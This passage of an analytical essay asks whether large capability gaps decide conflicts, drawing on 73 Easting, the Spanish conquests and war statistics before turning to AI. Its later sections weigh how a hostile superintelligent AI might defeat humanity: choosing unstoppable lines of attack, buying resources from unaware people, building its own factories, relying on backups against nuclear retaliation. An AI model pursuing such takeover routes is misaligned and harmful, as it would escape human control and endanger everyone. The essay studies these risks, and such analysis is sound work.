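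After dark the Iraqis counterattacked in several waves, supported by infantry on foot. The Americans broke up the attack long before it became dangerous. Within a few hours, the same American units had beaten the same opponent first as attackers and then as defenders, which is probably about as close as a real battle gets to swapping the roles. This fits the claim that when the capability gap is large enough, it doesn't matter much which side attacks.

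But the gap was in skill as well as technology. Iraqi crews parked their tanks behind piles of loose sand, which showed the Americans where they were and didn't stop a modern shell. Iraqi forward observers gave no warning of the attack, and Iraqi artillery was almost useless against moving troops. The Americans fought in a sandstorm and hit with 85% of their shots, at ranges of up to two kilometres.

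### Changing technology and skill separately

The American military and the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation, had reconstructed the battle in enough detail to simulate it on a computer. Biddle used these simulations to correct two Iraqi mistakes, the exposed positions and the lack of warning, and to remove two American advantages: thermal sights, which detect heat and so work through dust and darkness, and control of the air. Weeks of bombing had taught Iraqi crews to shelter away from their vehicles, so many tanks were empty when the ground attack began.

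| Iraqi mistakes | American advantages | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed positions and no warning | Thermal sights and control of the air | 2 |
| No warning | Thermal sights and control of the air | 5 |
| Exposed positions | Thermal sights and control of the air | about 2 |
| Neither | Thermal sights and control of the air | almost 50 |
| Exposed positions and no warning | Control of the air | 16 |
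| Exposed positions | Control of the air | 39 |
| Exposed positions and no warning | Neither | 40 |

The fourth row matters most for the claim about capability gaps because it shows what happens when one side has much better equipment but both sides are equally skilled. Biddle explains in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997) that the simulation gives both sides American-quality troops except where he adds a mistake. In this row, the Americans kept all their technology and skill but lost more than 70% of their vehicles, while Iraqi losses fell from 86 to about 30, so the attack appears to have failed.

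Digging in properly removed most of the benefit of the thermal sights. A tank hidden below ground level stays hidden until its own crew sees a target, so the fight starts at a range where both sides can see each other. A warning gave the crews time to return to their tanks, which cancelled the indirect effect of the bombing.

Biddle concludes that technology and skill multiply each other's effects instead of adding to them. Better weapons make an opponent's mistakes more damaging, and an army that makes few mistakes loses much less to better weapons. The attacker needs skill too. When Biddle changed only the American formation, letting it straggle, its losses rose from two vehicles to more than 25.

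If skill multiplied the effect of technology, a side's effective effort in the contest formula would be its technology times its skill. In the simulation, correcting one Iraqi mistake multiplied American losses by 2.5, and correcting the other made almost no difference. Simple multiplication would therefore predict about five American losses with both corrected, but the simulation produced about ten times as many. Either mistake alone gave the Americans a way to destroy the brigade, much as a single unfixed flaw can be enough for a hacker to break in.

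These simulations cover one battle in a flat desert, and they never made the better-armed side defend. American training exercises support the same conclusion, though. At the time, army units with the best American tank regularly fought mock battles in the Mojave Desert against a very experienced opposing force that simulated the main Iraqi tank, and they almost always lost.

### Would either advantage have been enough?

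The political scientist Daryl Press thinks the Coalition could have won as easily with either better technology or better troops alone. At Burqan, an oil field in Kuwait, US Marines without the newest equipment repelled an Iraqi counterattack without loss. At Wadi Al Batin, modern American tanks won at short range, where their better sights should have mattered less.

Biddle replies that Burqan was one of only two large fights in which the Coalition defended, and that defenders have often repelled clumsy attacks with ordinary weapons and few losses. He also denies that the Iraqis at Wadi Al Batin were skilled, since at least 76 of their tanks scored only four to 11 hits in total at point-blank range. They still destroyed four American tanks, so the armour wasn't invulnerable.

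Biddle and Press are partly answering different questions. Biddle wants to explain why so few attackers died, and says that nobody was surprised the Coalition won. On the question of who wins, Press may well be right about this war. The Coalition had better weapons and better soldiers, and it outnumbered the Iraqis in the theatre as a whole, so it had no material handicap to overcome. At 73 Easting the attackers were outnumbered, but they could count on reinforcements.

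### Small forces that took empires

The Spanish conquests seem to show a capability gap overcoming far smaller numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about AI risk, argues in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) that a small force with modest advantages can conquer a large part of the world. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and 13 horses, and the Aztec capital Tenochtitlán, a city of over 200,000 people, fell within about two years. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and soon captured its emperor.

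Steel armour, horses and guns helped the Spaniards, but Kokotajlo doubts that they explain everything. He thinks that 500 local warriors probably wouldn't have conquered Mexico even if Cortés had given them all his equipment and trained them to use it. He suggests that the Spaniards also had better strategy and diplomacy, learned from earlier conquests. His third example is Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513, usually with about a thousand soldiers. Some of Afonso's opponents had more cannons than he did.

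Historians object to counting only the Spaniards among the attackers. Restall (2021), in *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán*, writes that Spaniards made up less than 1% of the attackers during the siege. Most of the rest were Nahuas, as the Aztecs were, and many had been Aztec subjects. Kokotajlo's own figures for the final assault are about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 allies against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders, so the two sides may have been about equal in size.

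The Spaniards' allies had their own aims. In Discover Magazine's *The Fall of the Aztec Empire*, the scholar Carballo says the Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs, probably saw the Europeans as one more power that could help them. Empires in the region mostly taxed their subjects and otherwise left them alone, so the Tlaxcalans had little reason to expect total domination. Restall also argues that the siege did not complete the conquest. About a thousand Spaniards remained in a fragmented empire, and they and their allies fought on for another 26 years.

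Camilla Townsend accepts that the Spaniards' Indigenous allies were essential but thinks technology explains why they stayed. In *Burying the White Gods* (2003), she describes the Spaniards burning more than ten Tlaxcalan settlements, one with over 3,000 houses, before the Tlaxcalans made peace. Spanish armour stopped most arrows, and a few horses could turn a desperate fight into a rout. Local people could also see that more Spaniards kept arriving by ship. Townsend thinks some European expedition was bound to win eventually, even if Cortés had failed.

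An episode during the siege fits her account. At the end of June 1521, according to Restall, the defenders killed over a dozen Spaniards and captured 68 more, whom they executed. Tens of thousands of the Spaniards' allies went home, then returned in July, when the defenders were losing again. The allies seem to have backed whichever side looked likely to win, and Spanish weapons and reinforcements affected that judgement.

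The Spaniards' advantage also depended on terrain. On open ground they were nearly invincible, and in one campaign they fought for several weeks before the first of them died. But between 400 and 600 of them died in 1520, when the Aztecs drove them out of Tenochtitlán along narrow causeways. On at least two other occasions, ambushes in gorges killed more than 40.

Disease is harder to assess. HistoryNet describes a 70-day smallpox epidemic that killed tens of thousands of people in Tenochtitlán before the siege, including the emperor Cuitláhuac. According to a SuperSummary study guide, Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* lists epidemic disease first among five factors behind the conquest. Townsend replies that smallpox also weakened the Spaniards' local allies, so it can't have determined the winner. Kokotajlo first responded to critics by limiting his claim to times of chaos,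 then withdrew the limit after reading three long histories. Kokotajlo's best evidence here is Afonso's success, which involved neither plague nor civil war. But Afonso wanted only to hold ports, which is much easier than ruling an empire.

In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes conquest as persuading people to obey. Each victory brings allies for the next battle, so the conqueror never has to defeat everybody at once. This seems to describe the conquest of Mexico better than 500 men defeating millions. On this account, the outcome depends on whether the other side is divided. The Spaniards may have been unusually good at exploiting rivalries, but they didn't create the hatred between Tlaxcala and the Aztecs. A united Mexico could have starved them.

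### How often the stronger side wins a war

A few famous battles and conquests can't show how often a large advantage is enough. Arreguín-Toft, in *How the Weak Win Wars*, counted the results of 200 wars between very unequal opponents from 1800 to 2003. The stronger side won 71.5% of them, but its success rate fell over time:

| Period | Wars | Won by the stronger side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88% |
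| 1850–1899 | 78 | 79% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 49% |

The fall from 88% to 49% is too large to be due to chance, but the last step, from 65% to 49%, is a difference of only seven wars.

These figures measure resources more than capability. Arreguín-Toft multiplies a state's population by the size of its armed forces, and counts a war as unequal if one side's product is at least ten times the other's. He then halves the stronger side's product, because great powers have commitments elsewhere. A product ten times as large can mean a population and an army that are each only a little over three times as large. He leaves technology out of the measure and treats it as a multiplier of power. Better weapons may have helped the stronger side win so often in the early nineteenth century, but we can't tell how much from the table.

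Arreguín-Toft attributes both the defeats and the trend to strategy. A direct strategy aims to destroy the enemy's forces, or to defend against such an attack. An indirect strategy, such as guerrilla warfare, aims to wear down the enemy's will to fight. When both sides chose the same type of strategy, the stronger side won 76% of the time, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences. When they chose opposite types, it won only about 37% of the time. He argues that stronger states have lost more often because weaker opponents have increasingly refused to fight them directly.

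The sides in these wars chose their own strategies, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of strategy. A movement that can hide among sympathetic civilians is more likely to choose guerrilla warfare, and that sympathy would also help it survive. Nationalism and modern rifles also spread over these two centuries, and both may have contributed to the trend. Still, a difference as large as 76% to 37% would be hard to explain if strategy played no part.

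### Winning battles and outlasting an opponent

A guerrilla force can win a war without defeating the other army. Suppose 10,000 guerrillas lose 2,000 fighters a year and recruit another 2,000, while the occupying army loses one soldier for every 50 guerrillas it kills. The occupier can win every battle for ten years and still face 10,000 guerrillas. It loses only 40 soldiers a year, but it has to keep paying for the occupation as long as the guerrillas keep fighting.

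Better weapons might reduce the 40 deaths to ten. They do much less to stop people from joining the guerrillas, and weapons that kill civilians may lead more people to join. The guerrillas can succeed without defeating the occupier militarily, but they have to bear their losses for longer than the occupier is willing to bear its own.

A larger gap in power can work against the stronger side. In 1975 the political scientist Andrew Mack argued that powerful states lose small wars because they have less at stake. As Arreguín-Toft summarizes the argument, a wider gap makes the strong side less determined and the weak side more so. The weak side may be fighting for survival, while the strong state is in no danger of conquest, so its public or a rival elite can force it to withdraw. Arreguín-Toft accepts that this explains some defeats but says it can't explain why strong sides have won less often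 since 1800.

Whether a state has won can also depend on when the outcome is judged. A summary of *How the Weak Win Wars* contrasts the Soviet Union's failure in Afghanistan after a decade with America's victory there in 2002 after a few months. The four periods in the table contain 198 wars and 141 victories for the stronger side. The full count has 200 wars and 143 victories, so it must include both Afghanistan and the 2003 invasion of Iraq as victories. The United States easily destroyed the Taliban's government but couldn't keep its replacement in power, and the Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021 as American forces left.

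A capability gap large enough to defeat an army may not be large enough to control a country, because control requires people to keep obeying after the battles are over. A technological advantage can sometimes achieve both, as Britain held Sudan for decades after winning at Omdurman. An attacker that only wants to destroy something, or doesn't care whether the population survives, does not need the population's obedience.

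### Does the balance ever change much?

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok doubts that new technology shifts the offence-defence balance much. He points out that the rate of deaths in war has varied a great deal since 1400 but shows no clear long-run trend, even though armies went from swords and horses to tanks and aircraft. Computing became about ten million times cheaper after the 1970s, but hackers have not taken over the internet. He tentatively explains this by noting that attackers also have to defend themselves. An invader has to hold the territory it captures, and a hacker needs good security, so a technology that favours attack or defence may not change who is more powerful.

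*Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, a published reply, objects that global death rates don't measure the balance, which is specific to each conflict. A strong defence can increase deaths by making wars longer, as in the First World War. Territory may be a better guide, and control of it has become far more concentrated over the long run. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30% of the world's land, while the four largest political units of 100,000 years ago must have controlled far less than 1%.

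The reply also argues that a temporary advantage can be enough to destroy a society. It doesn't help a conquered people if their conqueror later has to defend itself against someone else. Tabarrok's long-run average could stay flat while individual societies disappear. The Aztec empire's permanent fall, for example, would barely show in a graph of this kind.

According to the reply, the worst wars have also become deadlier. No conflict before 1600 killed more than 100 people per 100,000 of the world's population, but several since then have. A commenter suggests this may only mean that more of the world now fights at the same time. The English Civil War killed perhaps 4.5% of the country's people but hardly affected the global rate. If the commenter is right, the worst wars may be no more destructive for the countries involved than they used to be.

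Tabarrok's argument is compatible with the claim that a large capability gap decides a conflict whichever side attacks. His evidence concerns what happens when technology spreads and both sides adapt, whereas the claim is about one side getting far ahead and acting before the other catches up. Even if the balance between attack and defence had been the same for equally equipped armies in 1498 and 1898, we could not infer from it what would happen if an army from 1898 met one from 1498. His point that attackers need defences is more relevant here, because a side that leads only in attack may still be vulnerable to retaliation.

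### The wars that nobody fights

All these figures describe wars that people chose to fight. A strong state can usually decide whether and when to attack a weak one, and it tends to avoid wars it expects to lose. This makes attackers look more successful than they would if their opponents were chosen at random. Their success may therefore reflect their judgement more than any advantage in attacking.

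Weak states also choose which wars to fight, and this pushes the figures in the opposite direction. A government that sees no hope of winning often gives in, so many of the strong side's easiest victories are never counted as wars. Suppose there are 100 disputes between strong and weak states. The strong side would be certain to win a war in 60 of them and would have a 50% chance in the other 40. If all 100 led to war, the strong side would win about 80. But if the weak side gives in without a fight in 50 of the hopeless cases, only 50 wars remain, and the strong side wins about 30 of them, which lowers its success rate from 80% to 60%.

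Arreguín-Toft counts only conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths a year, which leaves out some invasions. The capability gap was decisive when Germany invaded Denmark in April 1940, but that conquest wouldn't have qualified by itself because Denmark surrendered within hours.

Selection could also explain part of the decline since 1800 in the stronger side's success rate. European states conquered many weakly armed societies in the nineteenth century, and by 1950 few such societies were left to conquer. Later disputes may have led to war mainly where the weaker side had foreign weapons, good places to hide or strong popular support. The success rate would then fall even if a given gap in power mattered as much as before. Separating this effect from that of strategy requires evidence about disputes that ended in surrender or never became a threat of war, and those leave much poorer records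 than battles.

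## How far these results apply to conflicts between actors with AI

States choose which wars to fight and often how to fight them, whereas a chess engine has to play the game it is given. Some writers think this freedom would make a large capability gap more decisive in a conflict involving advanced AI than it is in chess.

### Choosing where to fight

In *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, Tyre argues from adverse selection, which happens when the other party picks the option that is worst for you. An attacker can choose any line of attack, and the defender has to respond to it. If defence has the advantage in nine fields out of ten, a sensible attacker uses the tenth. The more intelligent side can also look for the field where intelligence matters most, and perhaps use its gains there to get ahead in the others.

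Suppose, with invented numbers, that each line of attack has a 5% chance of being one the defender can't stop. An attacker who can think of ten lines has a 40% chance that at least one works, and an attacker who can think of fifty has a 92% chance. Both carry out attacks equally well, so the second attacker's advantage comes entirely from having more lines to choose from.

Tyre expects the range of options to keep growing. Even if nothing favours the more intelligent side today, the next generation of AI may open new fields within months, much as firearms and longbows ended the dominance of armoured knights. And if every kind of fighting depended only on resources, the more intelligent side could spend months or years beating the stock market or selling better products until it had more resources too. It might then win a fairly conventional war by building more drones. In odds chess, Leela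 can only make up for a missing piece by taking its opponent's, whereas an AI could buy the resources it lacks from people who don't know there is a conflict.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called the relevant chapter of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, "We'd Lose". A review in Lawfare quotes their comparison of humanity to "a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing down the firepower of a modern military". If the comparison is right, chess understates the danger, because a beginner who loses to Stockfish knows every move Stockfish is allowed to make, while the cavalry would lose to weapons it had never heard of. More practice with its own weapons wouldn't help the cavalry.

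Comparing a superintelligence to a modern military fighting an 1825 regiment assumes that the superintelligence has already turned its knowledge into equipment. A modern military has factories and fuel as well as knowledge. A single modern officer sent back to 1825 would know how machine guns work but would still have trouble beating the regiment, because nobody there could make the steel or the ammunition.

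Tyre's argument also works best when the more intelligent side attacks, because the attacker chooses the field. When the weaker side attacks, as people did when they used the ring against KataGo, this freedom counts against the claim that a large capability gap decides the conflict. In the example, a weaker attacker who knows only ten lines still has a 40% chance of finding one that works. A more intelligent defender can attack first, or search for these lines in advance and close them, but the search has to find them all.

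### The objection from Ukraine

Tyre includes a reader's objection that Russia failed to overrun Ukraine even though it could choose from all the kinds of attack available to a large modern army. The reader thinks that few weapons strongly favour attack, and that even those usually decide only one part of a war. For example, German submarines severely disrupted Allied shipping in the Atlantic during the First World War, but Germany lost.

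This second point changes the result from the invented numbers. If only a fifth of the unstoppable attacks are enough to win the whole conflict, the attacker with fifty options has about a 40% chance of winning instead of 92%.

Tyre is unsure what to make of the objection but offers two answers. First, total war is rare, because most aggressors want to take over what their victims have. Russia could have destroyed Ukraine with nuclear weapons if it had wanted to. Second, people mostly remember conflicts in which neither side had an overwhelming advantage, since very unequal ones end quickly or never start. Tyre guesses that AI systems might fight to the death more often than states do, if they care more about removing a future competitor than about taking what it has now.

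The first answer is more convincing for a hostile AI than for a state. A nuclear attack on Ukraine would have carried risks for Russia that an ordinary invasion didn't, so an attack that nobody can stop may still be too risky for the attacker. The war is also a poor test of a capability gap, because Russia's main advantage was in resources and Ukraine had Western weapons and intelligence.

### Where games mislead

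Real conflicts lack the fixed rules of games, so the stronger side can invent new moves. This supports the claim that a large capability gap decides a conflict whichever side attacks. How much the stronger side can invent depends on how well people already understand the field. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* uses chess programs to argue that superintelligence isn't omnipotence. Its author suspects that humans would at least have considered whatever a superintelligence might build to produce energy, because we understand the physics so well. There is more room for surprises with the human brain and the immune system, which we understand less well.

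Fixed rules also help the stronger player, because they let an engine calculate many moves ahead. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, argue that the real world is too chaotic for calculating that far ahead. They say that beyond some horizon, even a very intelligent planner can't predict events better than a simple rule of thumb can, so extra intelligence adds little to long-range strategy. As evidence, they cite scores on the Swedish army's entrance examination. The heads of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.2 for doctors, who earned a third as much. This is weak evidence about superhuman AI, because the data cover only humans and companies may choose their leaders for reasons other than intelligence. The argument from chaos is better, but it applies mainly to plans with many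 steps, so chaos would offer little protection against a quick attack with few steps.

In ordinary chess, both players also start with the same pieces. Whether chess therefore exaggerates the effect of a capability gap depends on which side has more resources in the real conflict. A rich state with better AI than a poor neighbour has an advantage in both capability and resources, while an AI that has just escaped from a laboratory has almost no resources.

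A third player can reverse the result. Suppose one state is ten times as capable as each of 12 rivals, all have the same budget, and skill multiplies resources. The state would easily beat any one rival, but together the rivals have 12 units of strength against its ten. Whether extra players help the stronger side therefore depends on whether they unite against it. In Mexico, by contrast, local allies joined the Spanish and made up almost all of their army.

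Games also have a clear end. A chess game is over at checkmate, whereas a conqueror still has to keep people obeying, and many strong armies have failed to do so. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* considers possible AI "wonder-weapons", such as a cyberattack that completely disarms an opponent. It concludes that they would give their owner a significant advantage but wouldn't remove the limits on turning military power into political results. This counts against the claim when the attacker wants control, but not when it only wants to eliminate its opponent.

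The two remaining differences both favour the weaker side. Winning a game of chess does the winner no harm, but a state can win a war and still lose its cities. Chess pieces also move at once, while satellites and missiles take years to build. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a person still has to wait for physical construction. The delay gives an opponent time to notice, copy the technology or find allies, although it can also let an attacker prepare in secret.

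### A superhuman AI against humanity

People own nearly all the power stations, chip factories and weapons. If skill multiplies resources, an AI with a millionth of humanity's resources would need a millionfold advantage in skill for an even fight. But humanity would never commit all its resources to one conflict, because most people would be busy with something else and some wouldn't believe there was an enemy. If people used a thousandth of their resources against the AI, a thousandfold advantage in skill would make the fight even.

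Unlike a chess player, the AI would also depend on its opponent, because people supply the electricity and working computers it needs. If it killed everyone before it could run power stations and make chips by itself, it would soon stop working. Until it could do both, it would have to keep enough people alive and cooperative.

In the passage that Tyre quotes, Yudkowsky replies that a sufficiently powerful AI could easily become independent of human infrastructure, needing only a reasonably fast connection to the outside world. In his mail-order protein example, the AI ends up with its own tiny factories. The argument for a sudden defeat relies heavily on this step, because the factories would remove both the AI's material handicap and its dependence on human infrastructure. Nobody has built such factories, and it isn't known how many experiments a superintelligence would need to build them.

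If the step fails, the AI needs people for longer, but it might not need to fight them. Companies already have commercial reasons to connect AI systems to laboratories, factories and power grids, and switching the systems off causes greater losses the more people rely on them. The AI's dependence on human infrastructure therefore protects people only if they notice the danger and are willing to accept the losses from acting on it.

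People fighting a hostile AI would also have AI on their side. Barak and Edelman distinguish AI with short-term goals, such as writing a program or designing a bridge, from AI that plans its own strategy over years. They compare a company run entirely by AI with one that has a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers. They expect the first company to have no insurmountable advantage, because the second can use AI for everything except setting its long-term goals. The relevant capability gap is therefore between the hostile AI and people equipped with AI, which is much smaller than the gap between the AI and people alone.

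They were writing when GPT-3 was a leading language model, and AI has since become much better at working alone. Claude Mythos Preview spent about 60 hours finding the weakness in HAWK, which still fits their category of short-term work because people could check the answer. Their assumption that the AI tools would be loyal is less secure. Tyre thinks that many fairly trustworthy AI systems might defeat even the most powerful one, but only if it isn't too far ahead and the others refuse to join it. Their success would also require that no cheap or easily hidden technology favours attack or the more intelligent side, which Tyre considers unlikely. If the defenders' systems are copies of the hostile AI or had similar training, they might share its aims or its blind spots. Several Go programs, for example, shared a blind spot for the ring.

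Threats may also work less well against an AI than against a government. A commenter on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay about whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence, points out that an AI could restore destroyed copies of itself from backups, so it might accept losing 99% of its side in return for destroying the enemy completely. The essay's author agrees that an actor with little to lose would be willing to strike with a much smaller lead. But backups need computers to run on, and an AI that still relied on human chip factories and power grids would have a lot to lose in a nuclear war.

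### How long a lead lasts between states or companies

Two rival states usually have more equal resources than an escaped AI and humanity do, and either could survive without the other. The capability gap between them may also be much smaller and may not last long enough to be useful.

The lag of four to six months between the best models and the best downloadable ones matters most for small states and criminal groups, which can use a downloadable model without building one. It is less informative about the gap between two leading laboratories, which do not release some of their strongest models.

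The length of a lead in months is also a poor measure of the capability gap when progress is fast. On the UK AI Security Institute's test network, AI went from always failing to always succeeding with five months of progress or less. A lead of a few months can decide a contest that takes hours, but it may matter very little in one that takes years. If a state with a five-month lead starts a three-year weapons project, its rival will have equally good AI for 31 of the 36 months, unless the leader uses the first five months to get further ahead.

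An advantage in computing power may last longer than an advantage in models, because a rival can steal or copy a model's files but not the computers needed to run it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*, the United States had about 75% of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025 and China had 15%. GPUs are the chips that train and run most AI. A rival with a fifth of the computing power can run only a fifth as many copies of the same model.

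In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, Yale political scientist Bracken (2026) doubts that any technological advantage lasts very long, because rivals copy it or come up with something better. Bracken concludes that the ability to change direction quickly becomes a major advantage in itself. However, a short lead can be enough for a side that is ready to use it at once.

A state with even a long lead in AI still has to find ways to use it. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington, assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and asks how it would change competition between America and China. CNAS expects that being first would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. The state would have to find specific valuable tasks that AGI can do more cheaply than the alternatives, and sometimes this could be unworkable.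 Even so, CNAS advises the United States to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first, and to rehearse when it might intervene to stop China from developing it.

CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly warns that winning the AI race guarantees no military benefit without a plan for turning capability into victory. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of an interview with two security researchers, notes that testing a breakthrough and fitting it into military doctrine takes far longer than making it. The strategist M.L.R. Smith argues in Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026) that judgement may matter more than intelligence as good analysis becomes available to everyone. That would reduce the value of a lead in AI only if AI remains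 worse at judgement than at analysis, which Smith leaves open.

A very sudden gain in capability would leave rivals less time to respond. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy expects AI to take months or years to reach superintelligence, which would probably give China time to notice an American lead and react. An unexpected algorithmic breakthrough could catch China off guard, but the institute would find that surprising after years of fairly steady progress.

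A company with much better AI than its competitors might beat them all in the market, but it has no army, and a government can seize its computers. To resist, the company would need a lead over the government as well.

### Why a weaker nuclear state doesn't need to win

A state has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. To deter a stronger opponent, it only needs to threaten more damage than victory would be worth. Winter-Levy and Lalwani told 80,000 Hours, a podcast and careers organisation, that states have struggled to impose their will fully on nuclear-armed rivals since nuclear deterrence began.

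If the weaker state launches its missiles first, the stronger one can destroy it in return but can't stop all of them. Both sides lose whichever one attacks. A capability gap can therefore decide the conflict only if it is large enough to remove the weaker side's ability to strike.

Nuclear weapons don't prevent every attack. In May 2025, India carried out air strikes deep inside Pakistan. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) calls this a rare conventional conflict between nuclear powers. A stronger state may still achieve limited aims, such as winning a trade concession or taking a disputed border post, if its opponent doesn't think the stakes are worth a nuclear war.

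To remove a second-strike capability, an attacker has to succeed against almost every weapon. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* puts China's arsenal at about 600 warheads. If an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one before launch, independently of the others, six survive on average, and the chance that none survives is only 0.2%. If missile defences then stop 90% of the survivors, the chance that at least one lands is still 45%. To be 99% sure that none lands, the attacker would have to cut each warhead's chance of getting through to about 1 in 60,000.

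In reality, the chances of destroying each warhead are correlated. Many warheads share a submarine, so missing one submarine means missing every warhead aboard, and a mistake in the tracking method could spare a whole fleet. This makes complete success more likely than in the example but makes failure much worse. The calculation also ignores warheads in storage, which couldn't be used to retaliate quickly.

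### What AI would have to achieve

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, lists six things that an attacker must do at the same time:

- Prevent the other side from launching as soon as its sensors detect the attack.
- Find and destroy its nuclear submarines within minutes.
- Find and destroy its mobile missile launchers.
- Destroy its hardened silos, which usually takes almost a direct hit.
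- Shoot down any missiles that survive.
- Overcome its own leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons.

Pimpale thinks that meeting all six requirements on the necessary scale has been possible but too expensive, and that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost enough to make such an attack realistic. Radar satellites can sometimes detect a moving submarine's surface wake. Satellites with lasers could find even stationary submarines at depths of up to 200 metres, though only in clear weather. Underwater drones could then follow the submarines, and the same radar satellites could look for mobile launchers. More accurate missiles would allow much smaller warheads, cutting the expected deaths from tens of millions to tens of thousands. Pimpale fears that leaders might find that number acceptable.

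Bracken also expects AI to make mobile targets much easier to track. He compares this tracking to the phone apps that American car insurers use to record where customers drive, how they brake and which family member is at the wheel. AI can combine many sources in the same way to follow a missile launcher. The comparison works less well for submarines, which spend months underwater.

Pimpale's argument about cost depends on what one side must spend to counter one more enemy weapon. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. The side with the missiles can always afford to stay ahead. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the side with the interceptors would have the advantage.

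But that is a hundredfold fall, and Pimpale predicts that AI could cut military costs about tenfold. A tenfold fall would only bring the interceptor's price down to the missile's. Even that looks ambitious on Pimpale's own evidence from two rocket companies, which spend between half and two thirds of their money on research, administration and sales. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach ten, AI would also have to cut the cost of building and launching rockets by two thirds or more. Pimpale expects larger savings on military equipment, which involves more paperwork and security checks.

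Stopping one missile from orbit takes many interceptors, because most of them will be over other parts of the planet when it launches. According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, the United States would need more than 1,600 to reliably destroy a single North Korean Hwasong-18, and many times more for a faster modern missile. If the number needed grows in proportion to the number of missiles, 50,000 interceptors could stop about 30 Hwasong-18s launched together from one area. That might be enough to stop the few missiles that survive a first strike, but not enough to stop a large, intact arsenal.

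The essay adds that a desperate state could deliver bombs by stealth aircraft or coastal torpedo, or smuggle them into the target country in advance. It could also build cheap decoys to use up the attacker's warheads. Even by the Trump administration's optimistic estimate, its Golden Dome missile defence system would take three years to build, long enough for a rival to build more warheads or sabotage the project.

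### Which states could lose their deterrent

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* reaches different conclusions about different opponents of the United States. China would probably keep its deterrent, despite having far fewer warheads than Russia, because it could use its own AI industry to improve its forces as fast as America improved its attack. Russia has a huge arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI. Its economy and equipment would probably become obsolete eventually, and it could then collapse politically, as the Soviet Union did, without losing a war. The smaller nuclear powers are the most vulnerable to a disarming strike.

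On this account, the size of a state's arsenal matters less in the long run than its ability to keep improving it. Nuclear deterrence gives a state time, but the outcome depends on whether it can use that time to close the capability gap. Past weapons arrived slowly enough for rivals to adapt. If the United States had instead suddenly acquired modern intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines, both sides would have been tempted to strike first.

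A leader may also get around deterrence without destroying any weapons, by making a series of demands that are each too small to justify a nuclear response. AI could help by persuading the other side's leaders or weakening its industry through hard-to-trace sabotage. But nobody can be sure which demand will provoke a nuclear response. According to the essay, leaders with trustworthy AI advisers would also probably be fairly hard to manipulate.

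According to the summary of Winter-Levy and Lalwani's interview, most leaders won't attempt a disarming strike without complete certainty, which AI can't provide, and the United States didn't use its early nuclear monopoly to conquer the world. Leaders may not need complete certainty, since both superpowers accepted some risk of nuclear war over Cuba in 1962. But deliberately starting a nuclear war is a much bigger step than risking one, and a 45% chance of losing a city would deter nearly any government that cares about its people.

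In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale says a state has a decisive strategic advantage if it can disarm all other states at once without suffering unacceptable damage. That is even harder than disarming one rival, because a country that has used its best weapons against China still has to deal with Russia. Goldstein and Salib therefore think, in a Lawfare article, that nuclear deterrence still matters more than anything else in the race to build AGI, including AGI itself. If AI leaves deterrence intact, the loser of the race can still avoid being conquered.

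### What rivals might do before the gap opens

In 2025, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued that a state that alone had superintelligence could dominate all others, partly by undermining their nuclear deterrents. They didn't conclude that a state should race for it, because rivals would see the danger and sabotage the project, first with spying and cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps by bombing data centres. They called the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

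On this view, a large enough gap would be decisive, but other states would try to stop anyone from gaining one. Their threats to do so are credible only if they otherwise expect to lose their nuclear deterrents. A Chinese government that trusted its submarines to survive would have much less reason to bomb an American data centre. IAPS also cites the difficulty of overcoming nuclear deterrence as a reason to doubt that superintelligence would bring a decisive strategic advantage.

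Sabotage also has to come early because, as Pimpale notes, damaging the leader's training runs no longer closes the gap once the leader has trained a sufficiently capable AI. The lagging state therefore has to act before it knows whether AI will ever threaten its missiles. It could build more missiles instead, but if the leader's AI makes interceptors and accurate weapons cheap, each new silo may cost more to build than to destroy.

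Both responses are dangerous even if the technology never works. A state that fears losing its deterrent may keep its forces on higher alert and plan to launch on the first warning, making accidental war more likely. Perry World House reports that nuclear states are already investing more in deterrence than in cooperation. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. China has been expanding its arsenal, and the United States is working on Golden Dome.

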